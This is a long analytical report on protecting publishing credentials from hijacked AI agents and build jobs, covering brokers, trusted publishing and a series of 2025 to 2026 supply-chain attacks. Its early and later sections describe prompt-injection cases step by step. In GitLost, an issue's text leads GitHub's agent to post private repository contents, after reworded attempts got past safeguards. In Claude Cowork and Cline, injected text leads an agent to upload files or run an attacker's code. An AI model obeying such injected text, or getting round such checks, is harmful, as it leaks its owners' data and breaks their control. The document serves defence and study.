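### GitLost: misuse without theft

On 6 July 2026, four months after GitHub described this broker, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

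The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written to look like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files (introductory documents) from the public repository and a private one, then posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi tried variations of the text until one that included the word "Additionally" got past them.

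The attacker needed no credentials, and the attack did not require the GitHub token to leave the gateway. Tying the token to a hardware key would have made no difference, because the program holding the key would have signed the agent's requests as usual. The limits on writing did not help because the attack needed only one comment, and the owner had set up the agent to post comments. A filter that removes passwords and web links would also let an ordinary README through.

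The published evidence is a demonstration in Noma's own repositories, and the attack depends on how the owner has configured the workflow. GitHub says that an agent can read only its own repository and public ones by default, and needs an additional token from the owner to read other private repositories. On public repositories, GitHub also filters out content from people without an established role in the project, so owners have to relax the filter for an agent that sorts bug reports from the public.

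GitLost therefore exposes only those organisations that have given an agent broad read access and let strangers write to it. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who advises owners to treat everything in the private repositories that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

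Replacing the token does little against this kind of attack, because the next malicious issue can exploit the new token. The logs may not reveal the attack either. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool result tricks an agent into sending out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Brokers that check what a request does

Unlike a key, a broker handles the whole request, so it can refuse some requests even when they come from the right agent. But a broker that adds the secret to anything the agent sends becomes a confused deputy itself. How much a stricter broker helps depends on whether it checks a request's destination, method or parameters.

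Anthropic found that checking only the destination of a connection was not enough in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A network filter allowed connections only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported an attack that used a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the API's address was on the approved list.

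The attacker in this case supplied a credential rather than stealing one. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes a request to its API only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there. It also noted that the established isolation software had worked, but the filter Anthropic had built itself had failed.

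Checking a request's HTTP method can separate reading from changing. This would stop a hijacked agent from deleting a repository if its task only requires reading. It would not have stopped GitLost, because fetching the private file was a read.

Checking the parameters can limit which repository, branch or package a request affects. GitHub's tools have a setting for which repositories an agent may read, and by default it allows everything the token can reach. GitHub also uses the same kind of setting to limit what the agent's other tools may write. If the owner in the GitLost demonstration had restricted the agent to the current repository, this would have prevented the leak even with the agent hijacked, because the agent would have had no private file to post. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code, which may be true of the hijack itself.

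Some agents do need to read private files and also post in public. A broker that looks at each request separately would allow both the read and the post, and so would allow the leak. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a method that connects the two. The broker gives the agent a set of secrecy tags, A, and gives each resource a set of its own, S. A private repository has a tag of its own, while a public issue has none. The broker then applies two rules:

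- The agent may read a resource only if S ⊆ A, meaning that the agent has every tag the resource has.
- The agent may write to a resource only if A ⊆ S, meaning that the resource has every tag the agent has.

An agent that may read the private repository has A = {private}. A public issue has S = ∅, the empty set. Since {private} is not a subset of ∅, the broker blocks the agent's comment regardless of its content, so it doesn't have to detect the injected instruction or the leaked text. The agent can't post harmless public comments either, so the owner would need to split the work between two agents and control what passes between them.

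GitHub had not switched on this protection when GitHub Next, its research group, described it. The system recorded where private data went but did not block it, and GitHub Next said its filter could not prevent leaks between repositories.

### The release agent with a bound or brokered token

The release agent's baseline token is a bearer token, so tying it to a key would require npm's cooperation. The maintainer could put it in a broker without npm's help. If the broker adds the token to every request the agent sends to npm, an attacker who copies everything in the agent's environment and comes back the next day cannot publish anything.

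An attacker who acts during the session still can. T is now the number of minutes for which the agent stays hijacked. If that is an hour, the bound is

D ≤ h × min(300, 30 × 60) = 300h

which is the same as the baseline. The broker reduces the damage only if the hijack lasts less than ten minutes. A hijack of four minutes, for example, allows 120 releases. The agent's own slowness may not help much, because an attacker who can run a script in the agent's environment can send requests as fast as the broker accepts them.

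The table compares two attackers. One copies everything the agent can read and returns the next day, and the other controls the agent for an hour.

| Where the account-wide token is | Packages poisoned the next day | Packages poisoned during the hour |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent, as a bearer token | 300 | 300 |
| In the agent, tied to a key the agent can read | 300 | 300 |
| In the agent, tied to a hardware key, with nonces | 0 | 300 |
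| In a broker that allows any request to npm | 0 | 300 |
| In a broker that allows only the repository's 40 packages | 0 | 40 |
| In a broker that allows only today's package | 0 | 1 |

The zeros hold only if the attacker cannot use the session to obtain another credential. Fett and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a hijacked web application to request a new token tied to the attacker's own key. That token works even after the application has closed. npm's July rule, which requires a second factor to create tokens or add maintainers, blocks the most obvious routes. The zeros also hold only if the hijack ends with the session, but it may continue if the attacker has poisoned the agent's long-term memory.

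In the last row, the maintainer has to give the broker the package's name before the agent reads any outside text. If the broker took the name from the agent, a hijacker could supply a different one for each request and reach all 300 packages.

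## Trusted publishing: how a build job proves its identity

Trusted publishing removes the need for anyone to store a publishing secret, whereas a credential broker only keeps a stored secret away from the agent. The registry accepts releases from a particular build job, and the job proves its identity with a short signed statement from the platform it runs on, such as GitHub Actions. These statements follow OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. Websites often use OIDC to let people log in with a Google account, but the identity can also belong to a machine or to a single run of a build job. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* explains how the security company worked with PyPI to build the first trusted publishing system using OIDC.

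### One release, step by step

The maintainer first logs in to the registry and registers a trusted publisher for the package. For a job on GitHub Actions, the maintainer enters the repository's owner and name and the filename of the workflow, which is the script that defines the job. The maintainer can also enter the name of a GitHub environment, a set of rules that a job must satisfy before it runs. None of this information is secret. npm requires a second factor to register a trusted publisher.

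Every release then goes through the same exchange:

1. Someone starts the workflow, for example by adding a version tag to the code, and the job builds the package.
2. The job asks GitHub for an identity statement. GitHub provides one only if the workflow file gives the job permission to request it.
3. GitHub fills the statement with claims, such as the names of the repository and the workflow file, and signs it with a private key.
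4. The job sends the statement to the registry.
5. The registry checks the signature with GitHub's public key and makes sure that the statement has not expired. It also checks the issuer (who signed the statement) and the audience (which service it is meant for).
6. The registry compares the claims with the publishers that maintainers have registered. If they match, it issues a publishing token.
7. The job uploads the release with this token, which soon expires.

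PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* gives several reasons for issuing a second token instead of accepting the identity statement directly. One is that leaked PyPI tokens are much easier to find. They all begin with the same few characters, so GitHub can spot them in public repositories and PyPI can revoke them automatically, whereas identity statements come from many issuers and look like random text.

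PyPI's publishing token lasts 15 minutes and covers every project for which the maintainer has registered that job. npm's token covers one package and typically lasts an hour, according to the registry's API documentation. If a job may publish 40 packages, a thief who copies one token can poison all 40 on PyPI but only one on npm. An attacker who controls the job itself can poison all 40 on npm too, by repeating the exchange for each package.

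### What each claim rules out

The table shows the checks for an example release on PyPI. Each row adds one check to those above it, and the last column shows who could still pass.

| Check | Example value | Who still qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | GitHub Actions | Any job on GitHub with permission to request a statement |
| Audience | `pypi` | Any such job that requests a statement for PyPI |
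| Repository | `octo-org/example` | Jobs in this repository, or in a later one with the same name |
| Owner's permanent ID | `1234567` | Jobs in a repository of this name that belongs to the original owner |
| Workflow file | `release.yml` | Jobs from a file with this name, on any branch |
| Environment | `release` | The same jobs, once they satisfy the environment's rules |

The first two checks exclude almost nobody, since anyone can open a GitHub account and run a job. The audience check only stops another service that receives a job's statement from passing it on to PyPI and posing as the job. In a guide for registries, Larson warns against relying only on the generic claims that every issuer provides.

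The repository check excludes outsiders. A stranger can copy a public repository and propose a change to it, but jobs triggered by the proposal normally cannot obtain an identity statement. The one dangerous exception is the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs jobs with the original repository's privileges. npm rejects identity statements from jobs started this way and, since October 2026, from jobs started by issue comments.

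The workflow check prevents the repository's other jobs from publishing. For example, a hijacked job that checks spelling in the documentation cannot claim to come from `release.yml`. But PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that anyone who can commit freely to the repository can also edit the release workflow and change what starts it. The security company BoostSecurity points out that the check accepts a matching filename on any branch, so the attacker's edit doesn't have to reach the main branch.

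Without an environment, anyone with write access to the repository can publish. Trail of Bits notes that many projects have dozens of inactive members who keep that access for occasional tasks and whose accounts may be poorly protected. It added the optional environment field for such projects.

If an environment has required reviewers, GitHub holds the job until one of them approves it. The job can obtain a statement that names the environment only after that approval. An attacker who edits the workflow could avoid the reviewers by deleting the line that mentions the environment, but the statement would then lack the environment claim, and the registry would refuse the release. The environment therefore restricts who can publish more than the other claims do, because an attacker needs a reviewer's approval as well as access to the code.

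It works only if the maintainer has set up the reviewers on GitHub and also entered the environment's name at the registry. If the registry's field is blank, an attacker can avoid review by deleting the line. The reviewers also can't stop someone who can change the repository's settings, as the attacker did at LiteLLM in October 2026. Other platforms may give the registry less to check. On GitLab, the statement identifies only the top-level script, so any job that script starts can get a matching statement.

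### A credential that nobody stores

Any attacker who gets into a build job, at any time, can take a stored token, and often every step of the job can read it too, which is how the Trivy scanner had access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March 2026. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. In April 2026, attackers used a long-lived token to publish a malicious version of lightning, another Python package. Nesbitt, who examined ten such incidents in a talk at PyCon US 2026, found nothing wrong with lightning's build job and concluded that trusted publishing alone would have prevented the attack.

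Trusted publishing also makes recovery easier. An attacker who loses control of the job loses access when the last token expires, even if the owner doesn't know which credentials were stolen. This avoids the mistake Grafana Labs made when it replaced all but one of its keys.

However, the build job's identity has become the credential, and it can be stolen. In May 2026, attackers running code inside TanStack's release job extracted its identity statement from memory and used it to publish, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds. GitHub's claim when npm introduced trusted publishing, that its credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", was therefore too strong. PyPI advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens" and to let only people they would trust with a token start a release job.

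A short lifetime does little to protect a token that an attacker can renew, and anyone who can start the release job again can get a new publishing token. The registration lasts longer than the token. On PyPI, it belongs to the project rather than to the person who created it, so removing a maintainer leaves any publishers they registered in place.

Trusted publishing can also help people notice an attack. GitHub says the community treats it as a reason to investigate when a package that has always used trusted publishing releases a new version by another route. For public packages built from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, npm normally publishes a signed record of where each release made through trusted publishing came from, called a provenance attestation. The attestation identifies the build job but doesn't show whether the code is safe.

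### Adoption since 2023

PyPI introduced trusted publishing on 20 April 2023, at first only for GitHub Actions, though PyPI (2023) said it hoped to add other platforms. No other registry was known to offer the method at the time. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, followed in December 2023. Socket reports that more than 14,000 projects on PyPI had adopted trusted publishing within 15 months, and PyPI (2025) counted about 45,000 by November 2025.

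npm made it generally available on 31 July 2025, for jobs on GitHub Actions and GitLab. It added CircleCI, another build platform, the following April, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) estimates that the supported platforms now cover a large majority of npm's publishers. That is the share who could use the feature, not the share who do. NuGet and Crates, which serve the .NET platform and the Rust language, also support trusted publishing. Swift's package manager does not yet. Braden (2026), in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*, proposed adding it on 30 November 2026 because the program supports only long-lived credentials for logging in to registries.

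Nesbitt's talk also included the best available measurement of how many Python projects still store a token. Between 9 and 11 May 2026, Nesbitt downloaded the GitHub repositories that PyPI packages link to and scanned them with zizmor, a program that looks for security weaknesses in workflow files. About 152,000 repositories had workflow files, and about 56,000 of those used the standard publishing action, a ready-made step that uploads a package to PyPI. About 22% of these had moved to trusted publishing, and the other 44,000 or so still stored a token. They included some of the most popular packages in Python, such as six (896 million downloads a month) and SQLAlchemy (335 million).

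PyPI's figure of 45,000 is much higher than Nesbitt's, which is about 12,000 (22% of 56,000), but the two count different things. PyPI counts projects with a registered publisher, whether or not they use it, while Nesbitt counts repositories, and one repository can contain many projects. Nesbitt's scan also missed some projects. About a fifth of the linked repositories had become private or no longer existed at the listed address, and zizmor does not recognise projects that publish through a shared workflow in another repository, which PyPI's trusted publishing doesn't support yet. At least one project that publishes this way, mistralai, had a stored token, so the number of projects with stored tokens is probably higher than 44,000.

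The scan also could not cover settings outside the workflow files. Some of the stored tokens may be available only after a required reviewer approves the job, and some projects that have moved to trusted publishing may never have revoked their old token.

### When a repository name changes hands

The registry has to recognise the right repository, and names are unreliable for this because people can give them up. Trail of Bits described the problem in 2023 with an imaginary GitHub user called hamilcar, who renames the account hannibal. Somebody else can then register as hamilcar and create a repository with the same name as the original. A registry that compares only names would treat the two repositories as the same.

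GitHub therefore agreed to include the owner's permanent numeric ID in its identity statements. PyPI looks up this ID when a maintainer registers a publisher, and refuses any later statement with a different ID. PyPI has no equivalent check for GitLab. If a GitLab user or group disappears and someone else takes the name, PyPI will accept the new owner's build jobs.

npm launched trusted publishing two years after PyPI and left the same gap open for GitHub, even though GitHub owns npm. Researchers at Bloom Security discovered the flaw and named it SlugFest, after "slug", the term for a repository's owner and name together. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GitHub's statements contained permanent IDs for both the owner and the repository, but npm did not check them.

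If a maintainer had renamed, transferred or deleted the registered repository, the attacker could create a new one under the old name and add a workflow file with the registered filename, without stealing a credential or hijacking a job. GitHub would then correctly certify that the job came from a repository of that name, and npm would issue a token for the maintainer's package. An environment check only helps if the registry has the right repository, so registering an environment would not have stopped the attack. The attacker could create one with the same name and no reviewers.

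Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million downloads a month between them, or several hundred each on average, so most were obscure. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent IDs only until the first release from the registered repository, so the flaw affected maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but had not yet published that way. GitHub retires the names of much-copied repositories when the owner renames or closes their account, and Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim.

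Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. Nobody knows whether anyone has used it on a real target. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do install them, but not that an attacker had altered this one.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A maintainer who registers a publisher must now complete a first release within two days, or the registration expires. That release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker would now have to take over the name within those two days, which is far less likely than finding one abandoned months ago. GitHub did not say whether npm also tied older registrations to a permanent identity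 if they had already led to a release. If npm did start checking the IDs after the first release, as Bloom says, those registrations were already safe.

### Several publishers for one package

Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publisher. Maintainers who used separate workflows for stable and test versions had to combine them or keep a long-lived token for one. A package can now have up to ten trusted publishers. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* explains that they are "independent and additive" and that a release needs to match only one.

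Adding a requirement to a publisher and adding another publisher therefore have opposite effects. A job has to meet all of one publisher's requirements, so each further requirement can only reduce the number of jobs that qualify. If J₁ is the set of jobs that match the first publisher, J₂ the set that match the second, and so on, the jobs that can publish the package are

J₁ ∪ J₂ ∪ … ∪ Jₙ

and each further publisher can only enlarge this set. Suppose a maintainer protects the stable workflow with two careful reviewers, then adds a nightly workflow with no environment and allows it to publish directly. The attacker will use the nightly workflow. npm's settings have no field for version numbers, so nothing in them confines that workflow to test versions.

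However, the maintainer can give each publisher different powers. By default, new publishers can only submit releases to a queue for a maintainer's approval, unless the maintainer chooses to allow direct publishing. Even with this extra risk, several publishers may be safer than the long-lived token that one of them replaces.

PyPI has allowed several publishers per project for longer, mainly because some projects build separate files for Linux, macOS and Windows and upload each from its own job. PyPI acknowledges in its documentation that it would be better to collect the files and publish them from a single job.

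### The release agent with trusted publishing

The maintainer in the release-agent example now takes the account-wide token away from the agent and registers the repository's release workflow as the trusted publisher for its 40 packages. Registering them all has taken a single command since February 2026, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). The workflow cannot publish the other 260 packages, which come from other repositories.

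Suppose an attacker who has hijacked the agent gains control of the release job. If T is the hour for which npm's publishing tokens typically last, the bound is

D ≤ h × min(40, 30 × 60) = 40h

compared with 300h for the account-wide token. The attacker needs 40 ÷ 30 minutes, or 80 seconds, to poison all 40 packages. Shortening the token's lifetime to PyPI's 15 minutes would make no difference. A remote attacker who copies everything in the job and returns the next day gets nothing, because every token has expired.

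The maintainer could also give each package its own workflow file, but whether this helps depends on what the attacker controls. The table compares an attacker who controls a single release job, and cannot use it to change the repository, with one who can edit the repository's code and workflows, as many coding agents can.

| Arrangement | Packages poisoned by controlling one release job | Packages poisoned by editing the repository |
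|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token in the repository's stored secrets | 300 | 300 |
| One workflow for 40 packages | 40 | 40 |
| One workflow for 40 packages, with a reviewed environment | 40 | 0, or 40 after one approval |
| 40 workflows, one for each package | 1 | 40 |
| 40 workflows, each with its own reviewed environment | 1 | 0, or 1 for each approval |

Separate workflow files give no protection against the second attacker, who can edit all 40. The zeros hold only if the agent cannot approve its own jobs or change the environments' rules, so it must not run with the maintainer's full GitHub rights.

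The figures below the first row also assume that the maintainer has revoked the old token. npm still accepts tokens alongside trusted publishing unless the maintainer turns them off in each package's settings. If the 90-day token is still valid and the attacker has a copy, the bound is 300h again.

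## When the trusted build job is hijacked

Once trusted publishing has replaced the stored token, an attacker can try to publish a malicious release by taking over the build job. A hijacked build job is the closest well-documented parallel to a hijacked agent, because it has a genuine identity and follows the attacker's instructions.

AI agents and build jobs are also exposed to attack in similar ways. An agent reads its owner's instructions together with text by strangers, and a build job runs its maintainer's script together with code by strangers. The build cache, where jobs store downloaded files for later jobs to reuse, is roughly equivalent to an agent's long-term memory. A harmful file in the cache can take over a job that starts hours later.

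The parallel between build jobs and agents is weaker in other respects. The steps of a build job are fixed in advance, so the maintainer can give a credential only to the step that needs it, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Attackers usually need a configuration mistake to get their code into a build job, and the maintainer can correct that mistake. But attackers may be able to hijack an agent with text alone, and no setting reliably prevents that. On the other hand, malicious code in a build job does exactly what the attacker wrote, while a language model may refuse or misunderstand the attacker's instructions. Attacks on build jobs therefore show what an attacker can do with a credential after a hijack, but not how often attackers will hijack agents.

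### The TanStack attack

TanStack published its packages through trusted publishing. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of them, two of each, without stealing an npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reconstructs how.

On 10 May, the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories under an unrelated name, which made the copy harder to find. The next morning, the attacker used the copy to propose a change. TanStack's ordinary tests did not run because they needed a maintainer's approval. But a job that measured how changes affected package size used the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger, which does not require approval. The job built the proposed code, which ran the attacker's program.

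The program placed altered files in the repository's cache at 11:29. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposal with an empty one and closed it. This left nothing for a maintainer to review, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the cached files as usual, and during the tests the attacker's code ran, took the job's identity statement and published the first set of versions straight to npm. The tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, which the malware didn't need. A second merge had started another run, which published the second set of versions a few minutes later. npm's rule against identity statements from `pull_request_target` jobs would not have helped, because these statements came from ordinary runs on the main branch.

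TanStack identifies three boundaries that failed, and notes that the attack needed all three failures:

- Code from a stranger could write to the repository's cache.
- The release job ran files from that cache.
- Any code in the release job could publish, not just the publishing step.

The maintainers had tried to secure the first boundary by separating the part of the size-measuring job that ran strangers' code, which they meant to give only read access. But GitHub's permission settings did not cover the cache, which jobs write to with a separate internal credential. If an agent can write to such a cache, N includes everything that the jobs running files from it can reach.

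Trusted publishing limited the damage. TanStack has 295 packages on npm, and the attack reached only the 42 that the hijacked job could publish. Seven people were maintainers of the whole group, and an attacker who stole a token with the full rights of any one of them could have reached all 295.

Short token lifetimes made no difference. According to the post-mortem, npm received about half of the 84 versions within a single second.

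Outside researchers reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts of its own, and it considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The maintainers had to wait for npm to remove most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. By then the malware was collecting credentials, including one that an attacker later used against Grafana Labs, from the machines that installed it.

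TanStack responded by removing the unsafe job configurations, clearing its caches and tying third-party build steps to exact versions, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). On 26 June, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that jobs started by outsiders can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This change would have blocked the method used in the TanStack attack.

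This defense does not block every attack that starts the same way. In July, attackers got into the build system of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing software interfaces, through another misconfigured `pull_request_target` job (Microsoft, 2026). GitHub's security engineers don't expect any single fix to be enough. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) presents a series of changes made over several months. One of them stops the standard step for fetching code from fetching an outsider's version under the most commonly exploited triggers, unless the maintainers opt out (InfoQ, 2026).

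### Credentials used outside the release job

In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache used by the build job for Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, so that the project's own release process built and published two malicious versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* found that the attackers then uploaded two more malicious versions with an API token that nobody had revoked and the workflow could still read. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

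The Python package of Mistral, a French AI company, may be a similar case. A malicious version appeared on PyPI on 12 May 2026, a few hours after the TanStack attack. Mistral (2026) attributes it to the same malware and found that a developer's device was involved. The project normally used trusted publishing, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository contains no release run for this version, so the attacker must have published it another way. A token stolen from the device is the obvious candidate, though Mistral's advisory doesn't identify the credential.

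Attackers poisoned the Python package lightning in April 2026, and the evidence there also points to a credential used outside the release job. The real job publishes lightning and two sibling packages within seconds of each other, but the attacker published only lightning, from a machine with a different version of Python. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* concludes that the attacker had valid publishing credentials but that the data don't show where they came from. Nesbitt's conclusion that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack therefore holds if the attacker stole a long-lived token, but perhaps not if the attacker took over a maintainer's PyPI account. The company's own advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), still described the root cause as under investigation.

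### Attackers who start or rewrite the release job

An attacker who can start the release job, or change what it does, doesn't need to steal a publishing credential or hide malicious code in a cache. The attack on elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data, began with a workflow that ran text from an outsider as commands. StepSecurity found that the attacker used this workflow's GitHub token to forge a release commit and start the project's real publishing process on it, without changing the main branch. VPN Central's *Popular PyPI package elementary-data was compromised to steal developer secrets* reports that Elementary afterwards replaced its PyPI credentials and moved towards OIDC, which suggests that the release job had used a stored token. Trusted publishing would not have stopped this attack, because the registry would still have received the release from the right job.

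On 30 April 2026, five days after the report about elementary-data, an attacker published a malicious version of intercom-client, the official JavaScript package for Intercom's customer-service platform. Socket's *Intercom’s npm Package Compromised in Ongoing Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* (2026) traces the release to a compromised employee account on GitHub, which was used to create a temporary branch and start an automated publishing job from it. Intercom's advisory (GitLab, *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg*, 2026) also reports the compromised account but says the company's build pipeline did not produce the release. StepSecurity (2026) found that npm's record lists GitHub Actions, authenticated through OIDC, as the publisher, which supports Socket's account. Both accounts could be right if Intercom means that its normal workflow did not run.

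Red Hat, the enterprise software company, lost control of 32 npm packages in much the same way. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker used OIDC tokens from GitHub Actions to publish malicious versions of all 32 in 72 seconds on 1 June. That is about 27 packages a minute, close to the 30 in the release-agent example. Because of the tokens, researchers first thought the attacker had compromised the build system rather than a developer's account. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) later traced the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious code-editor extension. With trusted publishing, a compromised developer account can lead directly to a compromised build system.

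In August, an outsider hijacked a release job without using anyone else's account. The job belonged to openapi-react-query-codegen, a JavaScript package that generates code. It started when somebody wrote a particular comment on a proposed change, and it then fetched and installed the proposed code. According to SafeDep, the attacker proposed a malicious change, and a comment then triggered the release. The attack produced ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). npm did not introduce its rule against comment-triggered jobs until October.

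The GHAPPIER attack of 9 September 2026 used this method in its simplest form. GHAPPIER is malware that an attacker added to dforge-mcp, an npm package that runs as an MCP server (a program that supplies AI agents with tools). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. Somebody used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. The working malicious version was the package's latest release for just under 36 minutes. The right to push to the main branch was enough to carry out the attack, and CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package.

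### An AI agent hijacked inside a build system

The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports inside a GitHub Actions job. Any GitHub user could start this second agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands and edit files. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that instructions hidden in an issue's title could hijack it. Eight days later, somebody attacked Cline by publishing an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts.

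The release could have been much worse. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) found that it matched the previous version except for one added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release was available for about eight hours.

The credential that made the release possible was a long-lived npm token, which belonged to a different job from the one that ran the agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains the route that Khan had found:

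1. The agent reads the malicious title and installs a package from the attacker's repository, which runs the attacker's code.
2. This code poisons the cache that the agent's job shares with the nightly release job.
3. The release job restores the poisoned files, which can then read its publishing tokens for npm and two stores of editor extensions.

The agent needed to read bug reports and perhaps label them. It also had access to a command line and a shared cache, which an attacker who hijacked it could use to gain the right to publish Cline.

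The evidence that the attacker took this route is strong but incomplete. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies an issue whose title contained injected text copied from Khan's public demonstration. Cline confirms that the attacker published with a compromised npm token. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* traces this token to the bug-sorting workflow, which the maintainers had removed without revoking the token. But SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the prompt injection as reported rather than established. GitLost, the attack on GitHub's own agent product, is better documented at every step, but it was a demonstration by researchers.

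Removing the vulnerable workflow prevented further attacks through it but did not revoke the token the attacker already had. Trusted publishing would have left the attacker no token to use later, but an attacker who got into the nightly job could still have published immediately, as happened at TanStack.

### What would have stopped these attacks

Maintainers can further protect trusted publishing by using an environment with required reviewers and by separating building from publishing. A build job with no right to publish installs the dependencies, runs the tests and produces the package file. A minimal publishing job then uploads the file. The publishing job restores no cache and runs no code from the project or its dependencies, so malware in the build job can't take the publishing credential.

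Separation stops the attacker from publishing directly, but the malware can still alter the file before handing it over.

The table gives estimates of whether each measure would have stopped each attack. They assume the maintainers had set up the measure correctly, the reviewers would have refused a release nobody expected, and the attacker would not have tried anything else.

| Attack | Credential used to publish | Trusted publishing | Environment with reviewers | Separate publishing job |
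|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first releases (December 2024) | The release job's identity | No, already in use | Probably not | No |
| Ultralytics, later releases (December 2024) | Leftover PyPI token | Only if someone had revoked the token | Probably not | Probably |
| Cline (February 2026) | Stored npm token | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| elementary-data (April 2026) | The release job's own, probably a stored token | No | Probably | No |
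| lightning (April 2026) | Unknown, used outside the release job | Yes, if it was a stored token | Unknown | Unknown |
| intercom-client (April 2026) | A build job's identity | No, already in use | Probably | No |
| TanStack (May 2026) | The release job's identity | No, already in use | Probably not | Yes |
| mistralai on PyPI (May 2026) | Unknown, used outside the release job | Only if no other credential could publish | No | No |
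| Red Hat (June 2026) | A build job's identity | No, already in use | Probably | No |
| openapi-react-query-codegen (August 2026) | The release job's identity | No, already in use | Probably | No |
| GHAPPIER (September 2026) | The release job's identity | No, already in use | Only with a second person as reviewer | No |

In six of the 11 rows, the project already used trusted publishing, and the registry accepted the malicious release through it. Reviewers would have helped most when the attacker started or rewrote the release job, because they would have been asked to approve a release that nobody had planned. They would have helped much less at TanStack, where a maintainer's own merge started the job, because the request would have looked routine and would not have shown the poisoned cache.

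A separate publishing job has the opposite strengths. It would have stopped the TanStack attack, because the tests failed and the publishing job would never have started. Malware that let the tests pass could have altered the package files instead, as happened in the first Ultralytics releases. Separation does not stop an attacker who can rewrite the workflow, because they can undo it. Projects therefore need both measures.

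A reviewer also has to be someone whose account the attacker does not control. In the GHAPPIER attack, the maintainer's own approval would have given no protection. The same may be true in the intercom-client and Red Hat cases, if the compromised accounts could approve releases.

The table doesn't show how common each type of attack is. It covers only attacks that someone discovered and documented well enough to identify the route. Attacks that were easy to notice are probably overrepresented, such as TanStack's, which broke the tests, and GHAPPIER, whose first malicious release could not be installed. The table also omits the attacks on LiteLLM, telnyx and AntV already described.

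### What provenance proves

If a provenance attestation is valid, the package came from a run of the named workflow on the named commit, and nobody has altered it since. This rules out a release that an attacker built on their own machine and uploaded with a stolen token.

A valid provenance attestation does not rule out malicious code. GDS K S points out in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the TanStack packages carried valid attestations. So did the malicious versions of dforge-mcp and openapi-react-query-codegen. As CloudSEK correctly wrote of the GHAPPIER case, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." In the TanStack case, the packages were malicious even though the source was honest. The release job ran on a commit that contained a maintainer's genuine fix, and the malware came from the cache. Someone who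 followed the attestation to the commit and read every line would have found nothing wrong. They would have had to rebuild the package from that commit and compare it with the published one.

The attestation for dforge-mcp, by contrast, points to the attacker's commit. Anyone who checked that commit could have seen the change, but few people inspect the source of a routine update before installing it.

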